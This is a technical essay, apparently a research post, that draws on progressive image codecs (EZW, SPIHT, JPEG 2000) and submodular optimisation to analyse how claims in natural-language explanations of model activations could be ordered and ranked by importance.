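Image compression engineers have dealt with truncated messages since the early 1990s, because a browser may have to show a picture before the whole file arrives. Codecs, the programs that compress and decompress images, can arrange the bits so that any opening stretch of the file gives a usable picture. Unlike a verbalizer, a codec follows an explicit ordering rule, so we can work out exactly what a bit's position means.

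### A file that works at any length

An *embedded* code is a stream of bits that contains all the shorter versions of the same message. *Embedded Image Coding Using Zerotrees of Wavelet Coefficients* (Shapiro, 1993) presented a fast and simple one. If one of Shapiro's files is cut after 10,000 bits, the decoder produces the same image as if the encoder had been limited to 10,000 bits from the start. A server can therefore store one file and send each user as much of it as they need. *An Embedded Still Image Coder with Rate-Distortion Optimization* (Li and Lei, 1999) describes a person who browses many rough images, picks one, and stops the download once the quality is good enough.

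Shapiro, Martucci and Czigler point out in *Compression of Multispectral Landsat Imagery Using the Embedded Zerotree Wavelet (EZW) Algorithm* that a cut can still waste bits if it falls in the middle of a codeword, because the leftover bits have no effect on the picture. The earlier calculation for text likewise assumed that unfinished claims have no effect. But a codeword is often only a bit or two long, while a claim may take ten tokens or more, so a codec loses much less this way.

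### Why the largest numbers go first

The codec first uses a *wavelet transform* to convert the pixels into numbers called *coefficients*. One step of the transform splits the image into a half-size version and three sets of details, for horizontal, vertical and diagonal features. Each later step splits the latest half-size version in the same way. Each coefficient gives the strength of one small pattern at one place and scale. Smooth areas produce detail coefficients close to zero, while edges produce a few large ones.

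The transform is orthonormal or nearly so, which means that it acts like a rotation and preserves distances. If $p$ stands for the pixels, $c_i$ for the coefficients, and hats mark the decoder's versions, then

$$\lVert p-\hat p\rVert^2 = \sum_i (c_i-\hat c_i)^2$$

In *A New Fast and Efficient Image Codec*, Said and Pearlman (1996) base their ordering rule on this equation. The decoder starts with every coefficient at zero. Receiving the exact value of $c_i$ lowers the total squared error by $c_i^2$, whichever other coefficients have already arrived. Because these reductions are fixed and add up, sending the coefficients largest in magnitude first gives the lowest error wherever the stream is cut off. The sorting argument for claims had to assume that the gains from claims are also fixed and additive.

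Shapiro's filters are not perfectly orthonormal, but Shapiro and colleagues consider the deviation negligible compared with the rounding error.

The choice of coordinates matters as well as the order. Shapiro and colleagues compressed satellite images of Kuwait that had seven spectral bands. At 1.06 bits per pixel, the errors of the seven bands added up to 62.45. When they first rotated the bands to their principal components, the total fell to 29.16 with the same codec and bit rate. Many of the original bands were strongly correlated, so the codec had been encoding much of the same information several times.

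### Four coefficients, one threshold at a time

The last digits of a large coefficient matter less than the first digit of a smaller one, so sending each coefficient in full would be wasteful. Shapiro's embedded zerotree wavelet coding (EZW) and Said and Pearlman's set partitioning in hierarchical trees (SPIHT) therefore work through a series of thresholds, each half the previous one. At each threshold, one pass finds the coefficients that are newly large enough to meet it, and another adds one bit of precision to those found earlier.

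Suppose an image has only four coefficients: 41, −22, 13 and 6. Before the decoder receives any bits, it takes all four to be zero, so the squared error is 1,681 + 484 + 169 + 36 = 2,370. The first threshold is 32, the largest power of two that doesn't exceed 41. When the decoder receives an interval for a coefficient, it uses the midpoint as its guess.

| Step in SPIHT | What the decoder receives | Decoder's version | Squared error |
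|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2,370 |
| Find at threshold 32 | 41 is between 32 and 64 | 48, 0, 0, 0 | 738 |
| Find at threshold 16 | −22 is between −32 and −16 | 48, −24, 0, 0 | 258 |
| Refine at threshold 16 | 41 is between 32 and 48 | 40, −24, 0, 0 | 210 |
| Find at threshold 8 | 13 is between 8 and 16 | 40, −24, 12, 0 | 42 |

Compared with guessing zero for every value, the first discovery removes 69% of the squared error, and the first two together remove 89%. If the encoder had sent 41 exactly before sending anything about −22, it would have used five more bits to remove a squared error of 49 while a squared error of 484 remained.

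The coefficient 41 appears twice, with −22 in between. The ideal message for two Gaussian components returned to the large component in the same way. In an embedded file, where a coefficient *first* appears indicates its size, but where it is later refined doesn't.

In the next step, the decoder learns that 41 is between 40 and 48 and changes its guess from 40 to 44. This raises the total error from 42 to 50, because 41 happens to be closer to the midpoint of the wider interval. For values spread evenly between 32 and 48, halving the interval reduces the average squared error from about 21 to about 5, so the refinement is worth sending even though it sometimes increases the error. A single explanation could mislead in the same way, since a claim that usually helps may raise the error for one activation.

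EZW refines a coefficient in the same round that it finds it, while SPIHT waits until the next threshold. On these four numbers, EZW would narrow the range for 41 to 32–48 before finding −22, and the error would fall from 738 to 690 to 210. SPIHT finds −22 first, so the error falls from 738 to 258 to 210. The refinement takes one bit and reduces the error by 48. Finding −22 takes two bits, one for its size and one for its sign, and reduces the error by 480. Both methods end with the same four guesses, so the order matters only if the bitstream is cut off between the two steps.

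Neither method ranks coefficients exactly. At threshold 16, a 17 and a 31 both count as large, and their order in the scan determines which one the encoder sends first. Yet finding the 31 reduces the squared error by 912, and finding the 17 by only 240. Said and Pearlman describe the result as a partial ordering, because sorting within each group would take more effort and bits than it is worth.

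### The cost of giving locations

A decoder that receives "between 32 and 64" also needs the position of the coefficient with that value. At low bit rates most coefficients are zero, so locating the few large ones takes many bits. Said and Pearlman note that position information uses a large part of the bit budget and needs more sophisticated coding than the values themselves.

Shapiro's solution uses the fact that each place in an image has coefficients at several scales. Each coefficient has four "children" at the next finer scale, which cover the same area. The zerotree patent in the European Patent Office's records is based on the hypothesis that if a coefficient at a coarse scale is small, those at the same place and orientation on finer scales are probably small too. When they are all small, the encoder sends a single symbol, a *zerotree root*, for the whole family. If there are two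 finer scales, that symbol covers the coefficient, its 4 children and its 16 grandchildren.

SPIHT applies similar tests to whole sets, such as whether any descendant of a given coefficient reaches the threshold. If the result is no, the encoder sends one bit for the entire set. Otherwise, it splits the set and tests the parts. The decoder runs the same procedure, using the received bits in place of the encoder's comparisons, so it recovers the coefficients' locations and order without a separate list.

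This gives each image its own order even though the scanning rule is the same for all. In the satellite experiment, the codec scanned the principal components from highest to lowest variance. But a large coefficient in a low-variance component still passed a high threshold and so entered the file early, which the fixed order of PCA alone doesn't allow.

### The most improvement per bit

Some coefficients take more bits to find than others, so a codec should not order them by magnitude alone. Li and Lei sort the possible next steps by *slope*, the reduction in squared error per bit. If the steps are independent, taking the steepest first gives the lowest error wherever the bitstream is cut. This resembles the gain-per-token rule for claims, but it is more reliable in a codec because the steps are so short that a cut partway through one wastes few bits.

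The slopes depend on probabilities. Let $T$ be the current threshold and $p$ the chance that an unseen coefficient reaches it. Write $H(p)$ for the average number of bits needed to report whether it does. If values are spread evenly within each interval, the expected slopes are

$$\text{find: } \frac{\tfrac{9}{4}\,p\,T^2}{H(p)+p} \qquad\qquad \text{refine: } \frac{T^2}{4}$$

The extra $p$ in the denominator accounts for the sign bit, which the encoder sends only if the coefficient turns out to be large. When $p = 0.5$, looking for a new coefficient reduces the error by $0.75\,T^2$ per bit, three times as much as refining a known one. Looking for new coefficients remains more efficient until $p$ drops to about 0.01. This agrees with the four-coefficient example, where finding −22 reduced the error more than refining 41.

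The best order can also place some bits for the next threshold, $T/2$, before the last bits for the current threshold, $T$. Coding a coefficient that has a 90% chance of passing $T/2$ reduces the expected squared error by about $0.37\,T^2$ per bit, so it should come before refining a known coefficient at the current threshold.

Li and Lei use expected slopes because the encoder and decoder can both compute them from bits they already have. Actual slopes depend on the original image, which only the encoder has, so the encoder would have to send the decoder the order of the steps, and Li and Lei conclude that this would easily cancel the benefit. To estimate $p$, the codec checks which of six neighboring coefficients, and the one at the next coarser scale, are already known to be large, and how often coefficients in that situation were large before.

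As a result, the order favors what is predictable. An isolated bright dot on a plain wall may have the same coefficient as part of a long edge, but its neighbors don't help predict it, so its expected slope is lower and the codec gets to it later. A reader who treated a bit's position as a measure of importance would underrate the dot, which might be the most interesting thing in the picture.

### How JPEG 2000 chooses its cuts

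JPEG 2000, an international image standard, controls its bit rate differently, using David Taubman's EBCOT (embedded block coding with optimized truncation). In *JPEG2000*, Taubman and Marcellin (2002) explain that the encoder divides the wavelet coefficients into blocks, typically 32 by 32 or 64 by 64, and compresses each into its own embedded stream. It makes three passes at each threshold, starting with the coefficients most likely to give a large improvement for the bits they use. The encoder can cut a block's stream at the end of any pass.

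The encoder can measure how many bits each pass used and how much error it removed before deciding what goes into the file. It then has to choose where to cut off each block's bits to minimize the total error for a given file size. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly (University of Washington lecture notes, 2004). Approximate methods work well because each block's curve of error against bits is almost convex, meaning that each further bit usually reduces the error less than the one before.

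Where a curve isn't convex, the encoder merges steps. Suppose block A starts with an error of 100 and block B with an error of 50, and each has the following passes:

| Pass | Bits | Error removed | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| A2 | 10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| A3 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| B1 | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| B2 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |

A2 is the most valuable pass, but the decoder can't use it without A1. An encoder that considered one pass at a time would send B1 and B2 first, because A1 alone removes little distortion per bit. Treating A1 and A2 as one step fixes this. The combined step uses 20 bits and removes 60 units of distortion, a slope of 3, so the encoder sends it before B1.

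| Bits received | Error if A1 and A2 are merged | Error if each pass waits for its own slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 125 |
| 20 | 90 | 110 |
| 30 | 65 | 100 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 |

To do this for a whole block, the encoder goes through the candidate cuts in order. Whenever a step is steeper than the one before it, the encoder deletes the cut between them, recalculates the slope of the combined step, and checks that step against its predecessor in the same way. The remaining cuts lie on the *convex hull* of the curve, which has the shape of a string pulled tight underneath all the points. The slopes between these cuts always decrease, so the encoder can sort the steps of all blocks from steepest to shallowest without sending any block's passes in the wrong order.

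In this example, the best choice with 10 bits is B1, which leaves an error of 125. With 20 bits, it is A1 and A2, which leave an error of 90. No single file can begin with both, so this is a case of a source that can't be refined without loss. The hull gives the best result at the end of each merged step, but not necessarily inside one. Even with merging, the codec therefore has to consider where cuts are likely. If users stopped after 10 bits more than five-thirds as often as after 20, it would be better to send B1 first.

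In the finished file, JPEG 2000 groups the steps into *quality layers*. In the example, the encoder might put every step with a slope above 2 (A1, A2 and B1) in the first layer and the rest in the second. Taubman and Marcellin say that stopping partway through a layer is possible but somewhat worse than stopping at its end. With only a few layers, the file ranks groups of steps rather than individual steps. Training with a few fixed prefixes would similarly rank groups of claims.

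### One image in several orders

The order in a JPEG 2000 file need not have anything to do with quality. Taubman and Marcellin describe four ways in which an image can build up as more data arrive:

- By quality, the whole picture appears at once and gradually becomes more accurate.
- By resolution, a thumbnail comes first and the picture then doubles in width and height.
- By position, the picture fills in roughly from top to bottom.
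- By component, a gray version might come first, followed by color and then any text laid over the image.

The file consists of packets, each holding one quality layer of one component at one resolution for one area of the image. Software can rearrange the packets without decompressing the image, and can switch from one order to another partway through a file. Tungsten Automation's *Jp2ProgressionOrder Enumeration*, the documentation for a programming library, lists five named orders, which sort the packets by these four properties in different sequences. The library's default order sorts by quality layer first.

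Each order has a practical purpose. Sending the image from top to bottom lets a printer with little memory print the page without storing all of it. That order is deliberate and stable, but it doesn't reflect importance. Someone who read it as a ranking would conclude that the sky matters more than the people standing under it. The warm-start template for explanations is comparable to an order by resolution or position.

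Even an order by quality depends on someone's definition of quality. The standard lets the encoder assign data to layers in almost any way. Taubman and Marcellin give the example of a medical image where a small region holds most of the diagnostic value. The encoder can put much more of that region's data into the first layers, so the region may be exact while the rest of the picture is still blurred. An explanation could likewise begin with the claims an auditor needs.

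A viewer can also choose the order while viewing the image. In one test, a user zoomed in on part of a large photograph, and the server sent only data relevant to that part. It had sent all its data for that part after 59.4 kilobytes, about 4% of the 1.47-megabyte file. Such a system is more useful than any fixed ranking for a person with a specific question.

### What a verbalizer lacks

Codecs can measure gains this exactly partly because the errors in separate coefficients add up. Each coefficient measures one pattern, and sending it reduces the total error by the same amount whatever else the decoder has. Claims in a text overlap and depend on one another, and the reconstructor is a language model that processes them together. The gain from a claim therefore depends on the other claims, so there is no fixed value to sort claims by. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that one can't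 tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a given explanation. A coefficient, by contrast, always refers to a known part of the transformed image.

A JPEG 2000 encoder also measures gains before it settles the order, while a verbalizer writes from left to right without running the reconstructor, so it has to predict which claim will help most from what it learned in training. A developer could measure the gains afterwards by splitting a finished explanation into claims and running the reconstructor on different combinations, then reorder the text. Five claims have only 31 non-empty combinations, and each would need only one run because the order of claims seems to have little effect on the reconstruction. The developer could then calculate the best order for any truncation distribution, even when two claims help only together. The reconstructor would need to have been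 trained on partial explanations, and the ranking would still apply only to reconstruction.

Finally, the decoder in a codec either follows the same ordering rule as the encoder or receives explicit labels. SPIHT and Li and Lei's method use a shared rule, while a JPEG 2000 file records how much each block contributes to each layer. The reader of an explanation has neither, so they can't be sure what the order or an omission means. Once SPIHT has finished its search at threshold 16 in the four-coefficient example, the decoder has received no value for 13 or 6, but the shared rule guarantees that both are smaller than 16. When an explanation doesn't mention a feature, the feature may be weak, or the verbalizer may have failed to name it.

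## Claims that overlap or depend on one another

How much a claim improves the reconstruction depends on the other claims in the explanation, whereas the coefficients in an image codec have fixed gains. A claim may repeat part of an earlier one and so add less than it would alone, or it may be useless until another claim supplies its context. So even if "important" means only "useful for reconstruction", there may be no ranking that is right for every reader.

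### Redundant and complementary claims

In the couplet explanation from Claude Opus 4.6, all five paragraphs mention a rabbit. Suppose mentioning the rabbit once raises FVE by 0.30 and repeating it adds nothing. The five mentions are then *redundant*, because deleting the rabbit from any one paragraph leaves FVE unchanged, even though deleting it from all five lowers FVE by 0.30.

Ordinary NLA explanations probably contain a lot of redundancy. *nla explanations can be shortened without harming* penalized a Qwen3-8B verbalizer for every token. A small penalty made explanations 28% shorter and left FVE almost unchanged (it rose by 0.007). Doubling the penalty made them about 40% shorter and reduced FVE by 0.015. Some of the shortening came from terser wording, and the experiment doesn't show how much came from dropping content. The reconstructor was accidentally left untrained in these runs,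 but repeating two of them with the mistake fixed gave similar results.

Redundancy makes deletion experiments hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was noisy within individual transcripts. Some of that noise may come from true claims that the rest of the text repeats, since deleting one of those raises the error only slightly. Dingeto found that explanations can pass the reconstruction test by conveying the gist, and when several claims convey it, deleting one of them doesn't remove it.

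*Complementary* claims have the opposite problem, because together they explain more than the sum of what each explains alone. Suppose one direction in an activation represents whether a remark about a meal is sincere or sarcastic. The remark is praise or complaint, the meal was good or bad, and all four combinations are equally likely. Praise for a good meal and complaints about a bad one are sincere, and the other two combinations are sarcastic. Given only "the speaker praises the meal" or only "the meal was burnt", the probability of sarcasm is still 50%. Each claim alone therefore has an FVE of 0 along this direction, but the two together have an FVE of 1.

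Even without such a strong interaction, the best single item may not belong to the best pair. Cover, who worked on successive refinement with Equitz, proved this for measurements in 1974. As a simple example, suppose half of a set of texts are poems and half are prose, and two tests are available to tell them apart. Test 1 is right 80% of the time for both poems and prose. Test 2 flags half of the poems and never flags prose. If only one test can be used, test 1 is better, because it is wrong for 20% of the texts and test 2 is wrong for 25%.

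A second run of test 1 leaves the overall error rate at 20%, because the odds are back to even if the two runs disagree. Two runs of test 2 miss only a quarter of the poems, so the error rate drops to 12.5%. One run of each test gives 15%. The best pair is therefore two runs of the worse test, even though the runs are independent once we know what kind of text it is.

### Three claims without a fixed ranking

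Suppose an explanation makes three claims of equal length. Claim A is vague and partly overlaps with both B and C, which are more specific and don't overlap with each other.

| Claims the reconstructor receives | FVE |
|---|---|
| A | 0.40 |
| B or C | 0.30 |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.45 |
| B and C | 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 0.62 |

A is the best single claim, but B and C are the best pair. An explanation that starts with A can't have B and C as its first two claims, so the best order depends on how often the explanation is cut after one claim and how often it is cut after two. B and C are interchangeable here, which leaves three orders to compare.

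| Order | After one claim | After two | After three | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.490 | 0.437 |
| B, C, A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.507 | 0.422 |
| B, A, C | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.457 | 0.377 |

If all three cuts are equally likely, the best order is B, C, A, with a sum of 1.52 against 1.47 for A, B, C. Starting with A gains 0.10 at the first cut and loses 0.15 at the second, so it is better when the first cut is more than 1.5 times as likely as the second. For example, A should go first if 60% of the cuts come after the first claim and 30% after the second.

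For independent claims of equal length, sorting by gain was best under any truncation distribution. Here the claims are also equally long and the cuts fall between them, but whether A comes first or last still depends on which distribution the developer chooses.

Swapping neighboring claims always sorts independent ones eventually, but when claims overlap or depend on one another, it too can get stuck. With equal weights and a starting order of A, B, C, swapping A and B lowers the average to 0.457 and swapping B and C changes nothing, so neither swap helps, even though B, C, A is better. Reinforcement learning could get stuck at the same order. Opening with B is better than opening with A only if C follows B more than two-thirds of the time. If the warm start taught the verbalizer to put A right after B, training would at first reward opening with A. The verbalizer would then write fewer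 texts that open with B, so it would have less chance to learn the better order.

### How important is claim A?

The obvious measures of importance rank these three claims differently. A is the most useful claim by itself, but it has the smallest *leave-one-out drop*, the loss from deleting a claim from the full text. The drop is 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02 for A and 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17 for either B or C.

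The *Shapley value* is a compromise between the two. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Imagine adding the claims one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. The Shapley value of a claim is its average marginal gain over all the orders. If $v(S)$ is the FVE from a set of claims $S$, and there are $n$ claims in all, the value of claim $i$ is

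$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the claims in $S$ come before claim $i$.

Three claims have six orders. A comes first in two of them and gains 0.40 each time. It comes second in two, after either B or C, and gains 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. In the last two it comes third and gains 0.02. Its Shapley value is therefore

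$$\phi_A = \frac{2(0.40) + 2(0.15) + 2(0.02)}{6} = 0.19$$

The same calculation gives 0.215 for B and for C.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Leave-one-out drop | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Shapley value | 0.19 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Marginal gain in the order A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Marginal gain in the order B, C, A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.62, the FVE of the whole text. The gains of the separate claims add up to 1.00, because overlaps are counted more than once, and the leave-one-out drops add up to only 0.36. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable items get equal shares, an item that never adds anything gets nothing, and when two projects are combined by adding their values, each item's share is the sum of its shares in the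 two projects.

Those are good reasons to use the Shapley value for dividing credit, but a writer can't use it to decide which claim to put first. A has the lowest Shapley value of the three and should still come first when most cuts come early. The average also includes orders the verbalizer would never write.

The Shapley value also depends on how someone divides the text into claims. If the explanation states B twice, B's leave-one-out drop falls from 0.17 to 0, because removing one copy leaves the other. Each copy's Shapley value is about 0.118, down from 0.215 for the single claim. Both measures fall even though the activation and the information in the text are unchanged. A claim's importance therefore depends on which measure someone chooses and what they count as a claim.

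A developer can compute all of these measures from the FVE of each combination of claims. *NLA ordered-features* lists about ten features, and ten features have 1,023 combinations.

### When gains only shrink

A ranking is much safer if claims can overlap but never help one another. The mathematical name for this is *submodularity*. A measure $v$ is submodular if adding a claim to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside it:

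$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) \;\ge\; v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T) \qquad\text{whenever } S\subseteq T \text{ and } i\notin T$$

Under this condition, a simple *greedy* method works fairly well. It begins with the best single claim and keeps adding whichever remaining claim helps most. Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Submodular Maximization*, go through the classical proof, which also assumes that adding a claim never does harm. Let $v_k^*$ be the value of the best possible set of $k$ claims. Adding all $k$ of them to the current text would make up whatever it still lacks compared with $v_k^*$. Since gains only shrink, the separate gains of those $k$ claims must add up to at least that much, so at least one of them makes up $1/k$ of the shortfall. The greedy choice is at least as good, and each step therefore leaves at most $1-1/k$ of the previous shortfall. After $k$ steps,

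$$v_k^* - v(S_k) \;\le\; \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k} v_k^* \;\le\; \frac{v_k^*}{e}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible value at every length, and at least 75% for two claims.

Bienkowski and colleagues also describe a better method, which finds a single order guaranteed to reach about 73% at every length. It picks a target set by how much value the set would add for its size, adds all its members, and then picks the next target. It has to find the best set of every size first, so it may be slow. They also construct a case in which no order reaches more than 80% at every length. Some loss is unavoidable even in the favorable case, because the best short list and the best long list can be different.

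The three-claim example isn't submodular, because C adds 0.05 after A but 0.17 after A and B. Raising the values of the two pairs that include A from 0.45 to 0.52 would fix this, and A would still not belong to the best pair. In the original example, greedy selection picks A and then B, which gives 0.45, or 75% of the best pair's 0.60. The order B, C, A also falls to 75% of the best at its worst point, after one claim, so the two orders tie when judged by their worst prefix.

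Ranking search results in an online shop is very close to ordering claims under random truncation. Asadpour, Niazadeh and Saberi (2020), in *Ranking an Assortment of Products via Sequential Submodular Optimization*, model customers who look at a random number of items before they click on one or give up. A second product just like the first adds little to the chance of a click, so they assume that this chance is submodular. Their method achieves at least 63% of the best possible expected engagement. The customer's patience corresponds to the cut point, and the chance of a click to the FVE. For an NLA, however, this shows only that a reasonably good order exists and that someone who can measure the gains could find it. A verbalizer has to learn the order from rewards, which the proof doesn't cover.

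Greedy selection also has guarantees for measures that are nearly submodular. *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011), by Das and Kempe, studies how to choose variables to predict a quantity, scored by $R^2$, the same kind of measure as FVE. It defines a *submodularity ratio*, which is the sum of a group of variables' separate gains divided by their joint gain, in the worst case. In the three-claim example, the worst case is adding B and C after A. Separately they gain 0.05 each, or 0.10 in total, and jointly they gain 0.22, so the ratio is 0.45. The guarantee for greedy selection is $1-e^{-0.45}$, or about 37% of the best value, far below the 75% it achieves here. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) extends these guarantees to faster versions of the greedy method.

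For the sarcasm example, the ratio and the guarantee are both 0. Suppose an explanation contains that pair, which adds 0.50 to the FVE together and nothing separately, along with eight minor claims that add 0.01 each. Greedy selection would put the minor claims first, so the first two claims would give an FVE of 0.02 instead of 0.50. Treating the pair as one step would solve the problem, much as a JPEG 2000 encoder merges a weak pass with the strong one that depends on it.

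*General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* (2017) covers a broader class of measures, in which every set contains at least one item whose removal lowers the set's value by no more than the average value per item. The three-claim example belongs to this class. For these measures, some order always achieves at least 38% of the best possible value at every length, but greedy selection has no guarantee. The sarcasm pair is outside this class because removing either claim eliminates all of the pair's value.

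### When to expect shrinking gains in explanations

The gain from each claim should mostly shrink when several claims describe the same thing. The genre of a text, its tone and a typical quotation from it all point to the same region of activation space, so each makes the others less necessary. The gains from claims about unrelated features should nearly add up, so a list of short, self-contained features is the most favorable format.

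Gains can grow when one claim changes how the reconstructor should interpret another. For example, "The final token is 'bank'" leaves two meanings open, and a claim about a river settles which one applies. A correction has no value without the statement it corrects. A claim that rules out possibilities without changing their average can also become useful once a later claim breaks the symmetry between those that remain. I suspect most pairs of claims in existing explanations overlap more than they depend on each other, because much of the text describes the same passage repeatedly, but no published NLA study appears to have measured this. A researcher could check by comparing each claim's gain alone with its gain after the others.

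### Grammar and the order of words

Grammar constrains word order regardless of importance. In "The text is a poem about a rabbit", the most informative word comes eighth. If each word is one token, cutting the explanation at a length chosen uniformly from 1 to 150 tokens keeps "rabbit" 95% of the time, so its late position hardly matters. If the explanation instead has a 20% chance of ending after each token, "rabbit" is kept only 21% of the time. Training with very short prefixes would therefore favor headline-style phrases like "Rabbit poem", which put that word first.

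The general part of an English sentence often has to come before the specific part. One of the Gemma explanations in *Some observations about NLA explanations* begins "Literary narrative pattern: formal English countryside setting" and then mentions a medieval tavern. Once the reconstructor has the tavern and the countryside, the words "literary narrative" probably add little. Like claim A, they are a reasonable opening if the explanation stops there, but mostly wasted if it continues. The verbalizer could write the details first, but the sentence would be less natural, which the drift penalty discourages.

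Some claims also can't come first because they refer back to something. "This makes a rhyme with 'habit' likely" is useless before the reader knows what "this" is. The sentence that explains "this" may have little value of its own, but it has to come earlier because the next sentence depends on it.

Cutting a sentence short can reverse its meaning. "The user claims to be a doctor, which is false" is misleading if it stops after "doctor". Adding text can therefore make the reconstruction temporarily worse, but the guarantees for greedy selection assume this never happens. The risky places to cut vary by language. Japanese, for example, usually marks negation at the end of the verb, which comes at the end of the sentence. Cutting only between complete features, as *NLA ordered-features* does, prevents the problem within a feature, but a cut can still mislead when features refer to each other.

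### Reading the position of a redundant claim

Two almost equally useful claims can end up at opposite ends of a list if they overlap. Suppose X is worth 0.31 alone, Y is worth 0.29 alone, and the two together are worth 0.32. If X comes first, Y adds only 0.01, so it belongs below any independent claim worth 0.02 or more. If training had slightly favored Y instead, Y would be at the top and X near the bottom. A reader who compared two NLAs trained from different seeds might find the first and last claims swapped and conclude that the order was random, although both texts were nearly optimal.

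The same effect complicates the deletion experiment on Gemma. Removing the first two of the three paragraphs together did little harm, so they can't contain much useful information that the last one lacks. But they could still contain much of the same information as the last one. Comparing the FVE of the first two paragraphs alone with the FVE of an empty explanation would show whether they do.

When claims are complementary, the later one gets the credit. In the sarcasm example, whichever claim comes first adds 0, and the other adds the entire gain. On the demonstration page for *NLA v3*, a large jump in FVE at the fourth line might therefore be partly due to the second line, which made the fourth one useful.

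A late claim may therefore be redundant without being unimportant. If it repeats something essential, a reader could delete the earlier version and keep the later one with almost no loss. Repetition can also be useful to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighboring tokens, and they place more weight on claims that recur. Random truncation discourages repetition within a single explanation, but not across the explanations of different tokens.

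## What reconstruction counts as important

Even if random truncation worked perfectly and every explanation listed its claims in the best order for reconstruction, the first claim might describe something the model hardly uses, or information an auditor already has. Nobody has checked this on explanations trained with truncation, but experiments on ordinary NLAs and simpler systems give a fairly good idea of what squared error favors.

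### Two directions in an activation

The squared error from leaving out a direction depends on how much activations vary along it. The direction's influence on the output depends on what the later layers do with it. Suppose a model's activations vary independently in two directions, with a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second, and the later layers combine the two coordinates into one output number:

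$$y = 0.1\,x_1 + 2\,x_2$$

An explanation that gives $x_1$ exactly has an FVE of 0.9, and one that gives $x_2$ exactly has an FVE of 0.1. The best order for reconstruction therefore puts $x_1$ first. But a typical change in $x_1$ (one standard deviation, or 3) moves the output by only 0.3, while a typical change in $x_2$ moves it by 2.

Now take a second model with the same activations but the weights the other way round, so that $y = 2\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2$.

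| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from giving this coordinate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of output variance, first model | 2% | 98% |
| Share of output variance, second model | 99.97% | 0.03% |

Ranking features by their importance to reconstruction gives the same order for both models, but that order matches their influence only in the second model. The NLA loss doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't include the later layers.

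Ostrow, Qian and colleagues prove a general version of this in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026). The Jacobian lens finds directions by how strongly a small change along them alters the model's last layer at later tokens, averaged over many contexts. They show with a two-dimensional counterexample that a direction selected this way can account for arbitrarily little or much of the variance.

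This may be less of a problem in real models, where a direction with large variance is probably there for a reason. Ostrow and colleagues measured the effects of small changes along different directions in four open models, and the principal components had surprisingly large effects compared with random directions. In Qwen3-14B, their effects matched those of the Jacobian lens directions after the fifth direction. But the effects fell steadily from one Jacobian lens direction to the next, and were far less ordered for the other methods, including principal components. High variance therefore seems to be decent evidence that a direction matters, but weak evidence that it matters more than the direction with the next-highest variance.

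*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) gives a starker example from a smaller system, a network that controls an agent moving along a track, where the agent has to stop in the right place. It reports that the leading principal components did direct where the agent stopped. But the component ranked sixth by variance, which held only 4.1% of the total, also mattered, because clamping it at a set value cut performance on trials without a cue by 93%.

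A high overall score can also hide a large gap. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one direction holds almost all the variance of Qwen2.5-7B's activations. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction splits into two parts:

$$u_{\text{total}} = w\,u_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{rest}}$$

With $w$ at about 99.9%, the sparse autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance everywhere else. NLA training scales each activation to length 1, which should limit this problem because a few very long activations can no longer dominate the average. However, this scaling doesn't make the directions count equally. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that researchers have to measure explained variance and behavioral effects separately.

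### The words that survive a length penalty

The best available hint about what truncation would put first comes from the experiment that charged a Qwen3-8B verbalizer for every token. If each token costs $\lambda$, a claim that adds $g$ to the reward in $\ell$ tokens is worth including only when

$$\frac{g}{\ell} > \lambda$$

Raising the per-token penalty should therefore remove the claims with the lowest gain per token first. In the earlier example, claim A gained 0.040 per token and claim B gained 0.025, so a penalty of 0.03 would keep A and remove B. A uniform random cut rewards the verbalizer for sorting claims by gain per token, so if the gains are independent, the claims that remain at the highest penalty are those that truncation would put first.

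| Penalty per token | Length | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28% shorter | 0.007 higher |
| 0.002 | about 40% shorter | 0.015 lower |
| 0.03 | a few words, occasionally none | below the level after the warm start |

When the penalty on length was highest, the verbalizer usually repeated the end of the input. That is a sensible way to use three or four tokens for reconstruction, but a reader who has the input learns nothing from it. The developer who ran the experiment made the same point, and added that a model's awareness of being tested may take up little of an activation even though people care about it a lot.

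This is only a hint. The reconstructor in the main runs had learned only from full-length summaries and stayed frozen, and one trained on short texts might reconstruct more from a two-word topic. The two corrected runs gave similar results but didn't cover the whole range of penalties.

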